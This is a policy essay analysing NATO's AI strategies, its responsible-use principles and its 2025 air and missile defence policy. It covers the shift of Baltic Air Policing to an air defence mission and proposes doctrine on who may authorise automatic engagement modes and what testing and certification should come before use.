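NATO's members agree on several kinds of document, which differ in purpose and in how much the public can read.

| Kind of document | Purpose | Example | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Sets political direction | Air and missile defence policy, 2025 | Yes |
| Strategy | Sets aims and the work needed to reach them | AI strategies, 2021 and 2024 | Summaries only |
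| Doctrine | Gives forces common principles and procedures | Air and space operations doctrine, 2026 | Yes, though not all doctrine is |
| Standard | Makes equipment and procedures compatible | Message formats for Link 16 | Some |
| Rules of engagement | State when, where and against what forces may fire | Rules for the Baltic mission | No |

The full 2021 AI strategy is not public, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In November 2026, NATO again released only a summary, this time of a strategy for military communication networks that defence ministers had endorsed in June, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO accelerates adoption of 5G, 6G to counter cyber and hybrid threats*. The full AI strategies may therefore contain limits on weapons that the summaries leave out.

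### The six principles

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in its 2021 strategy. They apply to every type of AI throughout its life. The last column of this table shows how they would apply to a hypothetical classifier that labels drones for an air defence crew.

| Principle | What NATO and its members promise | What it could mean for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | To follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply | Lawyers check its use under the law of each nation that operates it |
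| Responsibility and accountability | To apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | A named commander answers for putting it into use |
| Explainability and traceability | To make AI appropriately understandable and open to review | Reviewers can examine its training data and test results |
| Reliability | To define each use explicitly and test the system for that use | Engineers test it on the radars and air traffic it will actually meet |
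| Governability | To detect unintended consequences and be able to disengage or switch off the system | The crew can stop using it when its labels look wrong |
| Bias mitigation | To minimise unintended bias in AI and in data | Engineers check whether it mislabels some friendly aircraft more often than others |

Reliability is probably the most useful of the six principles to a commander because it ties testing to a defined use. Engineers can test whether software labels small drones correctly over eastern Latvia with a particular radar, but "supports air defence" is too vague to test. The Ukrainian models that recognise drones by sound were much less accurate in spring than in winter, so even a change of season may require a new test.

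The principles are vaguer about human control. NATO asks for "appropriate" judgement, understanding and interaction between people and machines, but doesn't define "appropriate". A system with a human either in or on the loop could satisfy this. Governability requires people to be able to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour, but a missile launch may be the first sign of that behaviour.

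NATO's explanation of its principle on bias concentrates on personal traits such as gender and ethnicity, which matter for software that assesses people. An air defence classifier is more likely to be biased against a type of aircraft, for example because its training data contain few tracks of an ally's older fighters. The principle covers "any unintended bias", which is broad enough to include this.

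The public summary also does not define AI, so it is unclear whether the principles apply to Phalanx or to Patriot's automatic mode, which follow fixed rules. If AI means only machine learning, the principles would cover a learned model that only puts a label on a screen, but not an older system that fires by itself.

NATO calls the principles a baseline for its members and says they do not replace existing national or international obligations. The summary sets no penalty for a member that ignores the principles.

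### The 2024 strategy and the review board

NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024, partly in response to generative AI. In the public summary, NATO kept the four aims and the six principles and listed nine intended outcomes, up from six. Several of these outcomes concern testing. NATO wants an alliance-wide system for checking AI, using test centres linked to DIANA, its programme for developing new defence technology. It also wants members to commit to measurable steps on AI as part of its regular defence planning. NATO names accountability when people and machines work together as one of the issues that need attention.

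Neither summary mentions air defence. The 2024 version appears to be the latest AI strategy, although NATO's leaders discussed AI again at their summit in Ankara in July 2026. *NATO reaffirms alliance unity, collective defense in Ankara declaration* (Donmez, 2026) reports that they promised to adopt AI models and develop a shared "warfighting cloud". These promises add no rules about how NATO may use AI.

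The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member nominates one expert, is responsible for turning the principles into practice. When NATO (2022) set up the board, it asked for practical guides and a certification standard. The standard was to be a "process standard", which covers how a team develops and checks a system. A team could follow every step and still produce a classifier with too many false "hostile" labels, unless the process included a limit on them. Project leaders would also periodically assess their own work against the principles. NATO told the board not to create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly.

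The board has little power over the weapons. NATO's own organisations must follow the certification standard once the board issues it, but member states can choose whether to use it. Those states provide the aircraft, ships and missile launchers for NATO air defence. A national army could therefore put a learned classifier into one of its batteries without certification from the board, though it would still have promised to follow the principles.

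NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the board, which the command co-chairs, but does not mention a finished certification standard. Most of the AI tools it describes help with office work, intelligence or wargames. For example, AI FELIX sorts incoming documents at NATO headquarters and has cut processing time by 80%. If it makes a mistake, a document goes to the wrong desk. Experience with such tools may help the board write guidance on data and record-keeping, but it prepares the board poorly to judge software that advises on whether to fire.

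### The 2025 air and missile defence policy

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the current air and missile defence policy on 13 February 2025. It mentions AI once, in a paragraph on surveillance that describes good methods of combining and analysing sensor data as critical, "including potentially using Artificial Intelligence". The policy does not mention using AI to rank threats or choose interceptors.

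The policy contains nothing on automated engagement. It calls for rapid detection, decision and engagement against everything from small drones to salvos of hypersonic missiles, with central commanders setting direction and allocating resources while local ones respond flexibly. This demand for speed does not authorise firing without a person's approval, but the policy does not prohibit it either. It seems to leave members free to decide, under their own rules and within the law, whether to use the automatic modes they already have.

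NATO also treats offensive operations, which can destroy missiles before launch, as an integral part of air and missile defence. A general permission to use AI in "air and missile defence" could therefore cover strikes on launchers as well as the firing of interceptors.

The policy's description of air policing as a permanent peacetime task for fighter aircraft is already out of date, because NATO replaced air policing the following year.

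### How Baltic Air Policing became air defence

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets, so other allies have taken turns patrolling their airspace since 2004. The patrols identified and escorted Russian military aircraft, and for 22 years they never fired.

In September 2025, Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO responded with Eastern Sentry, an operation that sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members. Later that month, Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. In *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, Hinds (2026), the head of NATO's Allied Air Command, described air policing as law enforcement and air defence as warfighting. He wrote that modern war leaves no time for "burdensome political approval cycles" during an engagement, and that NATO had to adapt its rules of engagement. NATO's military headquarters was also leading a complete rewrite of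 the standing defence plan to align NATO and national plans.

Hinds also wanted AI and automation to speed up decisions, but he listed this separately from the question of permission. He did not propose letting machines decide when to fire.

The patrols fired for the first time on 19 May 2026, when a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia. A French jet shot down another on 8 June (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*). Both were suspected stray Ukrainian drones, according to The Straits Times' *NATO upgrades Baltic Air Policing mission to air defence*.

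At the Ankara summit in July, allied leaders agreed to change the Baltic mission. The summit declaration apparently doesn't mention the change. The Romanian text in Secunda TV's *Declarația Summitului NATO de Ankara* doesn't mention the Baltic mission, though it seems to be a draft because one sum is blank. The details come from ministers and armed forces. The new mission officially replaced the old one on 1 August 2026, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*.

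Engagement authority now starts with SACEUR, who delegates it through the air operations centre at Uedem to the pilot, whereas under the old mandate each shot was a national political decision. This account comes from *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, an article in the defence newsletter Großwald that draws on Baltic media and Reuters. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that once commanders have identified a threat and dealt with the risk to people on the ground, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button".

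The difference from earlier practice may be smaller than this suggests. Großwald also reports, citing Latvia's defence minister, that NATO command made the decision to fire on 8 June, almost two months before the new mandate began. It is unclear how much a pilot may decide alone. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reports that pilots can destroy threatening objects without further approval from governments, but it also cites Pevkur as saying that the Uedem centre will make the decisions. Perhaps Uedem gives permission and the pilot makes the last checks. ERR News' *NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission upgrades to air defense mission* (2026) reports that Pevkur said the main change was in the powers of SACEUR and the pilots, but declined to give details.

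People fill every role in this chain. SACEUR is a general, officers run the centre at Uedem, and a pilot fires the weapon. The new mandate reduces the need to consult governments, but it does not allow software to approve a shot.

Delegating a decision to people can save more time than automating the final step. If consulting a government takes five minutes, a drone flying at 40 metres per second covers 12 km in that time, and a cruise missile at 250 metres per second covers 75 km. Letting an officer at Uedem decide instead would save most of those five minutes, while automating the pilot's trigger would save a second or two.

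Nations can still attach restrictions, known as caveats, to the use of their own jets. The allies rotate every four months, so the response to a drone over the same town could change with the air force on duty. The authority also has a geographical limit. In November 2026, Poland suggested that allies shoot down Russian missiles heading for NATO territory while the missiles were still over Ukraine. Poland's defence ministry said NATO had rejected the idea, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

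Officials have described the change very differently. Pevkur said the average person would not notice much. In an interview relayed by Fronda.pl's *NATO. Nowe zasady nad Bałtykiem*, Rear Admiral Giedrius Premeneckas of Lithuania's defence staff spoke of completely new duties.

The change to the Baltic mission is part of a wider upgrade from air policing to air defence, which NATO made across the alliance during 2026. It supplemented the fighters on alert with land- and sea-based missile systems and anti-drone equipment. NATO's three air operations centres monitor up to 30,000 air movements a day. If software wrongly marked one in 10,000 of these as a threat, it would produce about three false alerts on the busiest days. Under air policing, a false alert would usually have led to an unnecessary flight. NATO is now readier to shoot, so it matters more that a person checks the software's classification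 before weapons are used.

### Engagements since August

On 14 August, two Italian Eurofighters and two Turkish F-16s took off after an unidentified drone entered Latvia. *Turkish F-16 jets based in Estonia join missions to down Russian drones* (Nazli, 2026) reports that one of the Eurofighters shot it down over an unpopulated area after positive identification. Uedem and Allied Air Command coordinated the operation. In mid-September, Italian jets shot down a drone over Lithuania for the first time. Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) describes the drone as probably Russian.

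In a less successful engagement on 11 November, NATO jets tried twice to destroy a drone and failed. The drone was detected at about 1:20 a.m. It flew from Belarus into Lithuania, briefly entered Poland, returned to Lithuania and later crossed into Latvia. The jets had earlier identified it near the city of Kaunas but held fire because it was over an urban area, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). Searchers in the Biržai district found the remains of a missile that had missed. A military official said the drone might have gone off course during a Ukrainian attack on Russia.

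tv3.lt's *Praėjusią savaitę NATO naikintuvai kilo kelis kartus* reports that Lithuania's defence ministry listed this flight as one to "identify and destroy" a drone. Under the old mission, the usual task was to identify and escort. Even after identifying the drone, the pilots had to consider the people below before deciding whether to fire. Faster approval over Kaunas could have endangered those people, and it would not have made the later missile hit.

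On 27 November, Latvia also used an interceptor drone, while NATO jets took off in response to a drone that had briefly crossed Latvia's eastern border. The interceptor returned to its launch site, and the Latvian military did not say whether anyone had destroyed the intruding drone, according to *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026). Operators can call off an attack after launching an interceptor that can return, which most missiles do not allow. None of these accounts mentions AI in the decision to fire.

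### Trials and programmes

NATO is nevertheless using more AI in the work that comes before that decision. Hinds says Allied Air Command is introducing the Maven Smart System, software that uses AI to combine and analyse military data, along with a system for exchanging data between allies. They are meant to give commanders a coherent picture from large amounts of sensor data. Hinds also wants forces to get from detection to attack "in seconds, not minutes", which would leave people little time to study that picture.

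The largest plan is the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, a network of satellites, radars, ground sensors, cameras and drones from Finland to Romania. If one part fails, another takes over. *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the network from internal papers that the German newspaper BILD obtained. It is meant to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. It is mainly intended to stop a Russian ground invasion, and attack drones and remotely controlled gun turrets would meet the invaders first. A spokesman for the U.S. Army in Europe and Africa said it would give commanders more time and better options, according to UNIAN.

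RMF24's *NATO opracowało „Teorię zwycięstwa” na wypadek ataku Rosji. Bloomberg ujawnia szczegóły*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the initiative is also part of SACEUR's secret plan for responding to a Russian attack, which relies on self-steering drones and AI-assisted targeting. These reports are evidence of what NATO intends to build for a land war but weak evidence about air defence, although a sensor that monitors the border for tanks may also detect a low-flying drone.

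NATO tested some of the technology at the FUSE event in Latvia on 29 and 30 October 2026. More than 30 countries and 100 companies took part, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*. Earlier events tested individual systems, and one project, the Layered Counter-UAS Initiative, is now linking anti-drone units to NATO's command networks. Another is testing whether allied forces can keep sharing data when an enemy disrupts their communications. Major General Arnoud Stallmann, a senior officer in the programme, said NATO did not yet have a complete answer to cheap drones. NATO calls the work experimentation, not procurement, and Stallmann's account includes no measured results.

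The trials also included Next Generation Targeting, which uses AI to combine data from different nations and suggest options. NATO wants it to cut the time between information and decision by more than half, and says that humans will keep authority over engagements. How meaningful that authority is depends on which steps are shortened. Suppose that staff now take seven minutes to gather the data and an officer takes three to decide. NATO could cut the total by about half, and still have a person make the decision, in two ways. If software gathers the data in under two minutes, the officer still has three minutes to decide, but if NATO halves both steps, the officer has only 90 seconds.

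## What would NATO doctrine need to add?

NATO's published texts do not specify who may switch on an automatic mode or what it may then fire at. The alliance could settle this now, because it is already revising its plans. *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (Altman, 2026) reported in September that NATO was adapting its air defence playbook after incursions by Russian drones and missiles. In October, *NATO drafts plan to defeat Russian attack with drones and AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that SACEUR was working on a strategy to combine drones and AI with traditional forces.

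Doctrine can establish who decides, on what evidence and within which limits. Exact speeds, distances and error rates belong in annexes and rules of engagement, which commanders can change faster and keep secret.

### Who may switch on an automatic mode

NATO could reserve this decision for a senior officer, such as the commander of an air operations centre. That officer sees the whole air picture and knows about allied flights that a local commander may not know about, such as fighters returning early. However, asking for permission takes time and needs a working link. NATO could instead leave the decision to the commander of each base, ship or battery, which fits the U.S. Army's preference for making decisions at the lowest possible level. A local commander can act within seconds and knows where debris would fall.

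After a warning of a raid, the operations centre could authorise automatic mode around a base from 22:00 to 06:00, and the base commander could switch it on during those hours if missiles appeared. Any qualified crew member should be able to switch it off. A crew member who did so wrongly could leave the base exposed, so the commander would also need a quick way to switch it back on.

### What the mode may engage

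A broad permission would let commanders use automatic mode against any threat in the air. NATO's present policy comes close to this by leaving the matter to its members. The Red Cross wants limits on targets, places and duration. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) also requires teams to constrain a system's behaviour, and suggests limits by place, time or function.

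Each authorisation could name the target, the area and the countermeasure. Permission to jam drones over an air base would then not cover firing missiles at them over a town. Doctrine would also have to explicitly exclude automatic strikes on launch sites, because NATO counts offensive operations as part of air and missile defence.

A narrow list does not cover new weapons. If it covered only propeller-driven drones, a system could do no more than advise when the first jet-powered ones arrived. An officer on duty would need the power to amend the list overnight.

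### When identification or communications fail

Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, describes a missile defence system that can respond by itself once all its subsystems show a green signal. The paper warns that this is risky when something happens outside the preset conditions. The green signals can confirm that the equipment is working, but they may provide no information about an unexpected aircraft.

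Doctrine needs a rule for tracks that remain unidentified when the time to decide runs out. Treating them as hostile endangers friendly aircraft with broken transponders, while holding fire lets more missiles through to the ship or base. Under either rule, the software should account for faults in its own equipment.

Suppose friendly aircraft fail to answer 2% of identification queries when the ship's equipment works, and hostile aircraft never answer. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. If the ship's equipment fails half the time, 51% of queries to friendly aircraft will seem to go unanswered, and a missing reply is only about twice as likely from a hostile aircraft. The Gettysburg's crew faced something like the second case, and a display based on the first would have misled them.

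Doctrine would also need to specify what a weapon system should do when it loses communications. JSP 936 tells teams to consider whether a failing system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", which for a launcher could mean holding fire or continuing to operate. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but adds that nobody can then recall a mistaken attack. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) imagines pilots who lose contact with headquarters during a strike and still decide for themselves whether to go ahead.

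An air defence crew that loses contact with headquarters can often still control its launcher. Doctrine could let the crew continue under its last orders, but require a launcher that loses contact with its crew to stop firing. An enemy might then try to disarm the launcher by jamming the link between crew and launcher. A buried cable would make this harder, but would be less practical for units that move often.

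### Putting national caveats into shared software

Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act. Two allies may operate the same system with different thresholds for permitting lethal action. Nobody has settled whose threshold applies, or who is accountable if the allies disagree. Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies start using a shared system.

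NATO would still have to choose which threshold prevails:

| Rule that applies | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The strictest of all the participants' | No ally contributes to a shot it forbids | One cautious ally slows everyone |
| The launcher owner's | Each nation controls its own weapons | Another ally's radar may guide a shot its government would forbid |
| The host country's | Residents live under one rule as foreign units rotate | Nations would have to let another state decide when their forces fire |

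The second option is probably the easiest to agree on because it is closest to how caveats work now. The host country could still add limits, such as a ban on interceptions over a city.

Suppose nation A owns a launcher with a 90% chance of hitting an incoming missile, and nation B owns one with a 70% chance. A's government has a caveat requiring a person to approve every shot, while B's allows supervised automatic fire. Software that doesn't account for the caveat will choose A's launcher, and the missile may get through before the shot is approved. Software that accounts for it can immediately fire two interceptors from B's launcher, with a 91% chance of a hit if the shots are independent. This respects A's caveat but uses one extra interceptor.

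Some caveats are much easier to encode than others. Software can apply "no automatic fire below 1,000 metres over this town", but "no excessive harm to civilians" requires judgement. A government that relies on wording like the second would have to turn it into measurable limits or insist on human approval. Caveats also change, and if a launcher has not received the current version, the safest default is to require human approval.

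### An illustrative table of authority

The entries below are illustrative and are not NATO policy. A system that can only "advise" keeps a human in the loop. One that acts "under supervision" has a human on the loop with enough time to stop it. A system acts "alone" if nobody could stop the first shot. Both automatic columns assume a commander has activated the mode for a stated area and period.

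| Track | Situation | Advise | Act under supervision | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | Peacetime | Yes | Jamming only, over a closed military site | No |
| Small drone | War | Yes | Yes, in airspace closed to friendly aircraft | No |
| Cruise missile | Peacetime | Yes | Only after a specific warning of attack | No |
| Cruise missile | War | Yes | Yes, with airliners excluded | Only in last-moment defence of a ship or base |
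| Unidentified crewed aircraft | Peacetime | Yes | No | No |
| Unidentified crewed aircraft | War | Yes | No | No |

In peacetime, an officer usually has enough time to approve a shot at a small drone detected a few kilometres away. The drone may belong to a hobbyist or have strayed from Ukraine. Over a closed military site, the system may start jamming by itself because a drone that crashes there is less likely to hurt anyone.

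In a wartime mass raid by small drones, an officer who had to approve every shot would have only seconds for each drone. If the system instead fires under the officer's supervision, the officer can watch the whole group and exclude any track that looks wrong. Friendly drones must stay out of the area, which will restrict the defenders' own reconnaissance. The system must not act without supervision, because small drones are usually slow enough for someone to intervene.

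**Cruise missile, peacetime.** The time budget gave the officer 34 seconds, so human approval is possible if the officer already holds engagement authority. A credible warning of a salvo would justify supervised automatic fire, but only after air traffic control had cleared the area, because an airliner can fly almost as fast as a cruise missile.

Against cruise missiles in wartime, the system normally operates under human supervision. It may act alone only when a missile is too fast or detected too late for a person to decide, because the missile would otherwise hit. This exception covers only a small, closed area and a limited number of launches. Even there, the system could destroy a friendly fighter that strayed in with a broken transponder.

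In peacetime, NATO fighters intercept unidentified crewed aircraft, but they also help airliners that have lost contact with air traffic control. The software may recommend sending fighters to look. A recommendation to shoot would need a separate human decision under national law.

In war, the pilot of an unidentified crewed aircraft may be an enemy, an ally or a defector. Waiting for human approval is risky, because an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second comes 7.5 km closer in 30 seconds and may release its weapons. The defenders can engage those weapons under the missile rules, but the aircraft may escape and attack again.

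Choosing the right row is the hardest part. If software labels an airliner as a cruise missile, the strictest rules are replaced by the loosest. The system should therefore apply the strictest row that the evidence has not ruled out. A track that could be either a missile or a crewed aircraft would count as a crewed aircraft, even though this would place some missiles under the stricter rules.

NATO must also decide how many seconds an operator must have for a response to count as supervised. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for a minimum of five, partly on the grounds that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation and that extra time helps noticeably up to about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who watch a road rather than a screen of tracks, so NATO would get a better figure by timing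 its own crews.

### What evidence should come before use

JSP 936 requires teams to define performance targets and meet them with a level of confidence that matches the risk, but it does not give numbers. For air defence, NATO would need at least two limits, one on how many harmless tracks a system labels hostile and one on how many hostile tracks it misses, because a designer can reduce either error by allowing more of the other.

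If NATO allowed one wrong "hostile" label per 10,000 civil tracks, testers would need about 30,000 civil tracks without an error to be 95% confident that the software met that limit. They could run the software alongside a crew and record its recommendations without showing them to the crew. One busy day of NATO air traffic might supply 30,000 tracks, but many of those flights follow the same routes in the same weather, so the test should cover several seasons and regions.

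Missiles are much harder to obtain. To show with the same confidence that it misses no more than 5% of them, a system would have to face 59 test missiles and miss none. Few allies could afford this for every software version, so they would have to simulate most raids and use some live firings to check the simulator. A realistic raid would include decoys, jamming and friendly fighters returning through the same airspace, preferably including one that cannot answer identification queries.

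Where AI replaces people or older software, Britain also allows a team to argue that the AI performs at least as well overall. This is sensible in principle, but it requires a reliable error rate for existing crews, and none is publicly available. Similar or better overall performance can still include a dangerous change, as the following invented test of a software update shows.

| | Old version | New version |
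|---|---|---|
| Correct on 900 jet-powered drones | 810 | 873 |
| Correct on 100 friendly fighters | 99 | 94 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.9% | 96.7% |

The update misidentifies six friendly fighters instead of one, although it looks like a clear improvement. JSP 936 requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update, partly because a network can lose an ability it already had. NATO could add a separate error limit for each kind of object. A separate team should hold some of the test data, as Britain requires, so that developers can't tune the model to it.

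Moving a model to a new region can affect how well it works as much as updating it can. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the image recognition in Maven, the American system that NATO's Allied Air Command is now introducing, was initially trained on data from the Middle East and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. A classifier approved for use in Spain would therefore need a new test before use in Estonia.

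### Records, incidents and crews

After a wrong engagement, investigators need to reconstruct what each person could have known. The system should record the tracks, the labels and confidence scores on each screen, the software version, the caveats in force and who activated the mode. Because these recordings would be valuable to an enemy, nations could keep them at home and agree in advance which parts allied investigators may see.

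Allies should also report near misses to one another. Suppose a software fault appears once in every 1,000 activations, and ten allies each activate the mode 100 times a year. Each ally would see the fault about once in ten years, while a shared register would record it about once a year. Governments may hesitate to report because an incident can expose a weakness or embarrass a commander. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes officers within units who report AI incidents locally, much as safety officers report accidents. NATO could ask each unit to appoint one and remove the unit's name before sharing the report.

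Certification should cover crews as well as software. JSP 936 calls training on unusual cases essential, including cases that force people back to older methods. A crew might have to pass a yearly test in which the system makes some wrong recommendations, plus a shorter test after any update that changes what the screen shows or when the system fires. Keeping the second test short would help stretched units, though it would still take people off duty.

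### Britain's model and independent certification

JSP 936 is useful to NATO mainly as a model of who must approve what. Each large defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, who reports on compliance every year. Projects with the highest ethical risk go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to a minister. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

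Under JSP 936, however, teams rate the risk that remains after safeguards, so a team that overestimates its safeguards may escape senior scrutiny. NATO could avoid this by fixing the approval level for any automatic engagement mode in advance. JSP 936 also leaves the central question of this section open, because it requires "meaningful human control" but does not list which systems are acceptable or which shots need approval.

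Practice lags behind the text too. *Laying the Groundwork* describes responsible AI in the ministry as "at a formative stage". CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a model that tested well can fail six months into use, and finds that Britain has not yet turned its monitoring duty into concrete contract terms. A 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, identifies eight areas of difficulty, including human-AI interaction and managing evidence.

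According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), the Pentagon's software purchasing rules cover AI testing well only when officials also apply supplementary guidance. Officials who overlook the guidance may fall back on tests designed for ordinary software. NATO should therefore make its testing requirements binding in the main text of its doctrine, even if the numbers are in an annex.

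NATO doctrine would need a rule on who should check the evidence. Under JSP 936, Britain must satisfy itself that any foreign AI it uses meets British policy. If ten allies each did this for one classifier with four updates a year, they would carry out 40 reviews a year. A certificate for each update that all ten accepted would reduce this to four. But an ally may refuse to hand over a model trained on secret data for testing, because the model is at least as secret as the data.

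NATO has been working on a certification standard for AI for years. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the deadline, but Britain still described the standard as under development in November 2024. ECFR goes further and proposes that an independent multinational authority certify, manage and distribute shared command software. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification before the government awards a contract, with a document for each model listing its known failures and unsuitable uses.

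Early certification can stop a poor design before a military depends on it, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) finds that when resources are limited, outside checks may be most valuable early. But a certificate issued before purchase can't cover later updates or new enemy tactics. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats assurance as something to prepare, establish and then maintain, which suggests that NATO's certificates should expire.

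Finding enough independent experts may be difficult. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that the supply of assurance services and the demand for them are both limited. Leaving the work to developers and their customers is also risky. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) points out that models built for the American military will probably never be released, so outside researchers will have no chance to find their faults.

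### Would detailed rules do more harm than good?

Numerical limits may age quickly, and a speed limit chosen for today's drones could be useless in a year. Britain reviews JSP 936 at least every two years, which is too slow for such figures. NATO could keep the division of authority in the main doctrine and put the figures in annexes, which it would revise every six months, or sooner after an incident. Crews would have to keep up with the changes, so some revisions might not be worth the confusion.

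**These additions may slow adoption.** The British Army warned in *Laying the Groundwork* that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic". The same report claims clear rules have given project teams more confidence to proceed, though this is the ministry's judgement of its own policy. NATO can limit the burden by reserving the heaviest checks for software that could change which object a crew attacks. It could also allow urgent waivers if they have an expiry date and a senior officer signs them.

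These additions may reveal limits to an opponent, so speed thresholds, error rates and launch caps should be secret. The division of authority can be public, since an enemy gains little from knowing that a person must approve fire on a crewed aircraft. An enemy could exploit that rule by flying crewed aircraft close to the defenders, but would risk its own pilots. Civil pilots must also know which airspace is closed, even if the military would prefer to keep it secret.

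**Thirty-two allies may agree only on vague text.** This is the most serious difficulty, because consensus already produced the vague word "appropriate" in NATO's principles. Oktenli's proposal is a partial solution, because allies need not agree on one threshold if they can agree on a common format for declaring different ones. A smaller group, such as the nations that defend Baltic airspace, could also adopt detailed rules first. Rules would then vary across the alliance, and a common format would not settle who is accountable when several nations contribute to one shot.

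Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that doctrine is enough and wants limits set in law. NATO can't legislate, but national parliaments can, and the shared software would then have to apply their laws as national caveats.

### Dependence on American software

An ally can't enforce its own rules if it doesn't control the software that applies them. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, argues in *Europeanising NATO* that Europeans assumed American weapons would keep following NATO's agreed principles, and that this assumption has weakened because Washington now puts more weight on speed and less on regulation. It says European allies should be able to use military AI without the United States.

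The U.S. Air Force manages a nominally open-source software standard for operating drones, but European manufacturers told ECFR that they had not received the source code for substantial parts of it. American export controls also cover some elements. Similar controls on mission-planning software and data initially prevented Ukraine from using British and French cruise missiles against targets in Russia. An air defence launcher that relied on American software or data could face comparable restrictions, although ECFR's examples concern drones and cruise missiles.

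The argument for American software is that it already exists. ECFR accepts that no ally outside Ukraine has achieved digital integration on the same scale. According to Digi24's *Cum vrea NATO să-și consolideze apărarea pe flancul estic*, the data system for NATO's planned eastern flank network, whose product manager is a U.S. Army major, links allied command systems that previously could not work together. Refusing such software now could leave gaps in the air picture for years.

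ECFR would prefer code that every participating government can inspect, and suggests Linux as a model, since many companies adapt the same software while a foundation maintains the core. If Washington refuses, ECFR wants the EU, Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine to build their own system, and accepts that this would be expensive.

Open code would help allies find hidden restrictions and check how caveats are applied. It would do less to explain a trained classifier, so allies also need the right to test it on their own radars and air traffic. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* makes a similar point using the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the American military faced losing a model it relied on and could not independently evaluate, even though it had bought from a domestic company.

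Whichever software NATO chooses, doctrine could require the right to run such tests and a fallback that works if the supplier withdraws. JSP 936 already advises British teams to check whether foreign export controls would stop them from modifying or operating a system. For air defence, the fallback might be an older fixed-rule program and a crew that can use it. Commanders could test the fallback by switching off the AI without warning during an exercise.
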